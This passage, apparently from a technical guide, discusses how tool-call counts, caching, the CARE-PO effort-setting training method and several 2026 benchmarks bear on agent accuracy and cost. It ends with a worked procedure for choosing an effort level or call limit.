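Ye and colleagues measured this effect in a 9B model on GAIA, a test of long tasks that require several tools. The model made 8.26 tool calls per question. The results came to about 13,100 tokens, but the model processed 104,400 tokens of context over all its turns. After training cut its calls by 59%, it processed 67% less context.

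Caching lowers the bill because the provider stores text it has already processed and charges less to reuse it on the next turn. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text and a discounted price to reuse it. If reuse cost a tenth of the normal price, the five results in the example would cost as much as 7,250 uncached tokens (6,250 to store them and 1,000 to reread them), and the three results would cost as much as 4,050. Five results would then cost 1.8 times as much as three, compared with 2.5 times without caching, so the bill would be closer to proportional to the number of calls.

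Caching doesn't shorten the wait for a tool or reduce the text the model has to write, and tool results still take up room in the context. It also works only while the earlier text stays the same.

### CARE-PO: one model with two settings

Most training methods in earlier sections fix the balance between calls and accuracy during training, so a developer who wants a different balance has to retrain the model. In November 2026, Ye and colleagues proposed CARE-PO, which trains one model with two settings and lets the user choose between them.

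They first audited 221 GAIA trajectories from two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B. A judge model marked each call that the agent could have left out or merged with an adjacent call. It marked at least one call in 82.8% of the trajectories, and 68.0% of all calls. The larger model was only slightly better, with marked calls in 80.2% of its trajectories compared with 85.7% for the smaller one.

These figures depend on the judge. Ye and colleagues compared the judge with a simple rule that catches near-identical calls, and the judge marked 99.8% of the calls the rule caught as removable. But the rule caught only about a sixth of the calls in that comparison, so the check doesn't show how accurate the judge is on less obvious calls.

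For each training task, a judge model reduces a successful trajectory to its essential steps. The number of these steps is the task's reference budget. The judge also lists the facts the agent has to find. A second prompt then checks whether the budget is realistic and raises it if necessary. The 300 training tasks have budgets of 3 to 5 calls, while the original trajectories took 7 to 12. Unlike OTC's estimated minimum, the budget stays fixed during training.

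The cost of an attempt, in budgets, is

u = (calls + repeated calls) / budget + (1 − coverage)

Coverage is the share of the listed facts that appear in the tool results. An exact repeat counts twice. A correct answer then earns

R = 1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ(1 − u))

which always lies between 0.5 and 1.5. A wrong answer earns at most 0.45, and only if the agent found some of the listed facts.

A tag in the prompt sets the effort to low or high. γ is 1.5 for low effort, about 0.67 for high effort and 1 when there is no tag. Close to the budget, one more call therefore lowers the reward 2.25 times as much at low effort as at high effort. If the agent answers wrongly but found useful facts, it also gets a higher reward at high effort than at low effort.

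Here are the rewards for correct answers to the café question, with a budget of three calls:

| Attempt | u | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three necessary calls | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, plus the calculator | 1.33 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| All five calls, including the repeated reading | 2 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| A lucky guess without tools | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows how the coverage term discourages guessing. An attempt that makes no calls finds none of the facts and incurs a penalty equal to the full budget. But this penalty also applies to an agent that already knows the answer. At low effort, on a task with a budget of three, such an agent would earn 1 for answering directly and 1.23 for finding all the facts in two calls. CARE-PO therefore teaches an agent to search efficiently but gives it little reason to stop searching for things it knows.

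GRPO normally gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt makes no calls and fails. To prevent collapse, CARE-PO adds the original successful trajectory to each group of eight attempts. That trajectory's reward raises the group's average, so the failed attempts get negative advantages. Training can reinforce the added trajectory but never penalizes it.

When Ye and colleagues trained the 27B model with their own version of OTC, its tool use fell to 0.01 calls per attempt after step 300. With CARE-PO, it levelled off at about three calls, even in a run of 1,000 steps. They didn't train a version without the floor, so the fixed budget or the coverage term may be part of the reason. Tool use didn't collapse under OTC at the two smaller model sizes.

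### What CARE-PO's two settings achieved

The GAIA results are averages of three runs on 165 questions. Each cell gives the success rate and the number of calls per question.

| Model | Before training | OTC | CARE-PO, low | CARE-PO, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5%, 8.27 | 28.1%, 4.14 | 31.9%, 5.01 | 31.9%, 7.60 |
| 9B | 40.2%, 8.26 | 40.6%, 5.01 | 39.8%, 3.42 | 43.8%, 4.44 |
| 27B | 51.3%, 10.66 | 52.1%, 5.57 | 57.4%, 5.20 | 54.7%, 6.12 |

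All the models made fewer calls after training, and none lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. The high setting improved accuracy over the low setting only at 9B. At 4B it added 2.6 calls per question without improving accuracy, and at 27B the low setting was more accurate and made fewer calls. The tag reliably changes how many calls the agent makes, but a developer can't assume that the extra calls will help.

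For the 9B model, one more call per question was associated with four more correct answers per hundred, or about 26 calls and 270,000 tokens of context for each additional correct answer. These are rough estimates, because four points on 165 questions is only six or seven answers.

Much of the reduction in calls came from runs that were failing anyway. Before training, the 9B model reached its limit of 20 calls on 15.6% of attempts, and nearly all of those ended in a wrong answer. At low effort, only 1.4% of attempts reached the limit, and that change accounts for 58.5% of the reduction. On the 37 questions that the agent answered correctly in every run, both before training and at low effort, it also made 57.5% fewer calls.

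But the judge classed 21% of the calls that disappeared at low effort as necessary. Their loss may explain the results on four datasets whose questions require linking a few facts. The trained 9B model was less accurate than the untrained one on all four, at both effort settings. On 2Wiki, one of the four, the success rate fell from 75.8% to 70.4% at high effort and 63.2% at low effort, while OTC scored 70.6%. On Bamboogle, another of the four, the model averaged only half a call per question at low effort.

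Neither the 27B nor the 4B model showed a significant loss on these sets, and the 4B model was significantly more accurate on three of the four at its high setting. The 9B model had cut its calls the most, to 23% of the original number at low effort, compared with 35% at 27B and 48% at 4B. Ye and colleagues point out that most of these questions need only two steps, so the agent can remove few calls before it starts dropping ones it needs.

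CARE-PO's agents could search the web, fetch the text of a page, run Python and read attached files, but they had no image tools. Nobody has yet shown that the same budgets and tags work for an agent that crops photographs. Such an agent may need to look at the same photograph twice, and the second look can resemble an unnecessary repeat.

### Evidence that extra calls can be worth having

Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *VTC-Bench*, gave models 680 visual problems and 32 image-processing tools. Many of the images were dark, blurred or rotated. Models that called a tool on more of the problems also tended to pass more of them. The table shows five of the eight models for which the paper gives call counts:

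| Model | Problems with a call | Calls per problem | Passed without tools | Passed with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 5.04 | 44.4% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.2% | 1.89 | 46.5% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.3% | 13.23 | 36.0% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.4% | 2.26 | 24.3% | 33.8% |
| DeepEyes | 66.3% | 1.90 | 26.5% | 29.3% |

This is a correlation across models, and the models differ in many ways besides how often they call tools. Gemini 3 Flash passed more problems without tools than GPT-5.2 did with them. A model with better vision may also be better at recognising when a tool would help, which would produce the same pattern even if the extra calls did not help.

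Across all eight models, the pass rate has a correlation of about 0.76 with the share of problems on which a model called a tool, but only about 0.10 with the number of calls it made. GPT-5.2 made seven times as many calls as Gemini 3 Flash and gained about as much from its tools. Zhu and colleagues traced each answer back through the calls that produced it and found that only 17% of GPT-5.2's calls had contributed. At most, the benchmark suggests that agents should be willing to use tools on problems designed to need them. It doesn't support making many calls on each problem.

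The pattern across models may not hold within a single model. Metis became more accurate with less tool use, and NTEP-R halved an agent's calls with no change in accuracy. To learn whether more calls would help a particular agent, a developer has to vary the number of calls while keeping the model the same.

A call can also be worth making for reasons other than accuracy. *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that book taxis for simulated users in Chinese. Annotators read two successful attempts at the same task and chose the more efficient one, without seeing the models' names or the call counts. In 22 of the test pairs, the attempts differed only in the number of tool calls beyond what the task needed. The annotators chose the attempt with fewer calls in 11 of these pairs and the one with more calls in the other 11.

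In all 11 pairs where the annotators preferred the agent that made more calls, the extra calls were mainly checks. In one pair, the passenger had asked for a non-smoking male driver and then changed the time of the trip. The agent that made ten calls applied the preference to the new booking, while the agent that made five dropped it. In another pair, an agent planning a sightseeing tour used 18 of its 28 calls to check travel times between stops.

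An even split in 22 pairs is weak evidence that people have no preference. The 95% confidence interval for the share who prefer fewer calls runs from about 31% to 69%. Most of the votes came from one annotator. When a second annotator labelled 23 such pairs, the two agreed on 78.3% of them. Han and colleagues built their efficiency score from a larger set of 320 votes, which did show a modest preference for fewer calls. Each extra call lowers the score by about 12%, and each extra message to the user lowers it by about 22%. By this measure, an agent should make one more call, or even two, if that avoids asking the user a question.

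Ride-hailing tasks have no images, and the annotators judged efficiency without paying for the calls or waiting for them. Still, the examples show why a developer should check what extra calls do before removing them. Many users would likewise want the café agent to search again if two websites disagreed about the founding year.

An agent that searches better can sometimes search less without losing accuracy. In *DORA*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained multimodal agents to answer questions about images using search engines. Their reward favours correct attempts with fewer searches, and a second training objective improves the quality of the searches. On three datasets, they report up to 8.4% higher accuracy than earlier methods, with 9.7% fewer search calls. The comparison with other methods can't show how much the preference for fewer searches contributed, but the result suggests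 that some agents search too often because their searches are poor.

A single effort setting for all questions can't correct every error. *MC-Search* (Ning, 2026) reports that leading multimodal models retrieve too much on some questions and too little on others. Lowering the effort would reduce the unnecessary retrieval but make the under-retrieval worse.

### Effort settings and call limits

Commercial models now have a setting for thoroughness. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* lists up to five levels for Claude models: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Lower levels produce fewer and shorter tool calls, but they also reduce the model's reasoning. The setting is therefore broader than CARE-PO's tag, and a drop in accuracy at low effort might come from less reasoning or from fewer calls. Anthropic describes effort as a signal to the model, not a strict budget.

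Anthropic recommends starting Claude Fable 5.2 at the high level, which gives most of the gain in capability; the highest level often adds only a little. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, it recommends medium for most work and warns that with long agent prompts, the low level makes the model more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. It tells developers using its current models to test the levels on their own tasks rather than carry over a setting from an earlier model.

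OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives similar advice. For GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI recommends for visual work, developers should start at medium and go higher only if the improvement is worth the extra time and tokens. For coding tasks, the guide also includes a prompt that tells the model, once the required tests pass, to test again only if something has changed or failed, or if a concern remains. The same rule could work for a visual agent, which would read a sign again only if the first reading was doubtful.

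Both companies let developers change the effort level mid-conversation without losing the cache, at least on their newest models. An agent can therefore start at a low level and move up when a question turns out to be hard.

Limiting the number of calls is a less precise control. The Decoder's *Prompting GPT-5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications* summarises OpenAI's advice for the older GPT-5, which included lowering the effort, setting clear criteria for searches and limiting the number of tool calls. When Ye and colleagues put a limit in the prompt for their untrained 9B model, it made slightly more calls (8.50 instead of 8.26) and its success rate fell by 4.8 points. Stronger models may follow such instructions better, but a developer should check.

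The agent cannot exceed a limit on tool calls that the software enforces. Such a limit is useful for stopping loops, like those in the attempts that reached 20 calls. It should be well above the number of calls in successful runs on hard questions, and when the agent reaches it, the agent should get a final turn to answer from what it has found.

### A procedure for choosing a setting

The following steps work for effort levels, call limits, or several versions of a trained agent:

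1. Run every setting on the same questions, several times each. Include a run without tools.
2. For each question, record the number of calls, the tokens (cached and uncached), any fees for the tools and the time taken. Include failed attempts, which are often the most expensive.
3. Sort the questions into easy and hard with separate tool-free runs of one fixed model, so that the groups are the same for every setting.
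4. For each group, plot accuracy against calls and then against cost. Drop any setting that costs more than another without being more accurate.
5. For each step up to a more expensive setting, divide the extra cost per question by the gain in accuracy. The result is the price of one additional correct answer.
6. Estimate what a wrong answer costs the user or the business. Move up a setting only if the price from step 5 is lower.

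Here is an example with invented numbers. Each cell gives the accuracy and the cost per question.

| Setting | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 95%, $0.01 | 40%, $0.03 |
| Medium | 96%, $0.02 | 55%, $0.08 |
| High | 96%, $0.05 | 58%, $0.25 |

On hard questions, going from low to medium thoroughness costs $0.05 more per question and raises accuracy by 15 points, which is $0.33 per additional correct answer. Going from medium to high costs $5.67 per additional correct answer. On easy questions, going from low to medium costs $1.00 per additional correct answer, and going from medium to high doesn't improve accuracy.

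If a wrong answer costs $0.50, as it might for a tourist curious about the café, the agent should use low on easy questions and medium on hard ones. If it costs $10, as it might for the publisher of a guidebook, the agent should use medium on easy questions and high on hard ones. Averaged over equal numbers of easy and hard questions, medium is worth using over low once a wrong answer costs more than about $0.38. A developer who looked only at that average would choose medium for everything at $0.50 and overpay on the easy questions.

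The cost of a wrong answer is hard to estimate, but a rough figure is often enough. In this example, any cost between $0.33 and $1.00 leads to the same choice. If the agent can say that it doesn't know, that answer needs its own cost, usually lower than that of a confident error.

A ready-made score that combines accuracy and tool calls also sets a trade-off between them, even if nobody chose it deliberately. Ye and colleagues multiply the success rate by (1 − calls/20), where 20 is their call limit. For the 9B model at low effort, saving one call per question then counts as much as gaining 2.4 points of accuracy. With a limit of 100, it would count as much as only 0.4 points. They base their main conclusions on success rate and calls separately, which is safer.

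With 200 hard questions, the three-point difference between medium and high effort is six answers, which could easily be chance. The developer should also confirm the chosen setting on questions not used to choose it, because the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is. In use, the questions won't be sorted in advance, so the agent needs a rule for telling hard ones from easy ones, based on something like the type of request or a first attempt at low effort. That rule will make mistakes, so the final test should include it.
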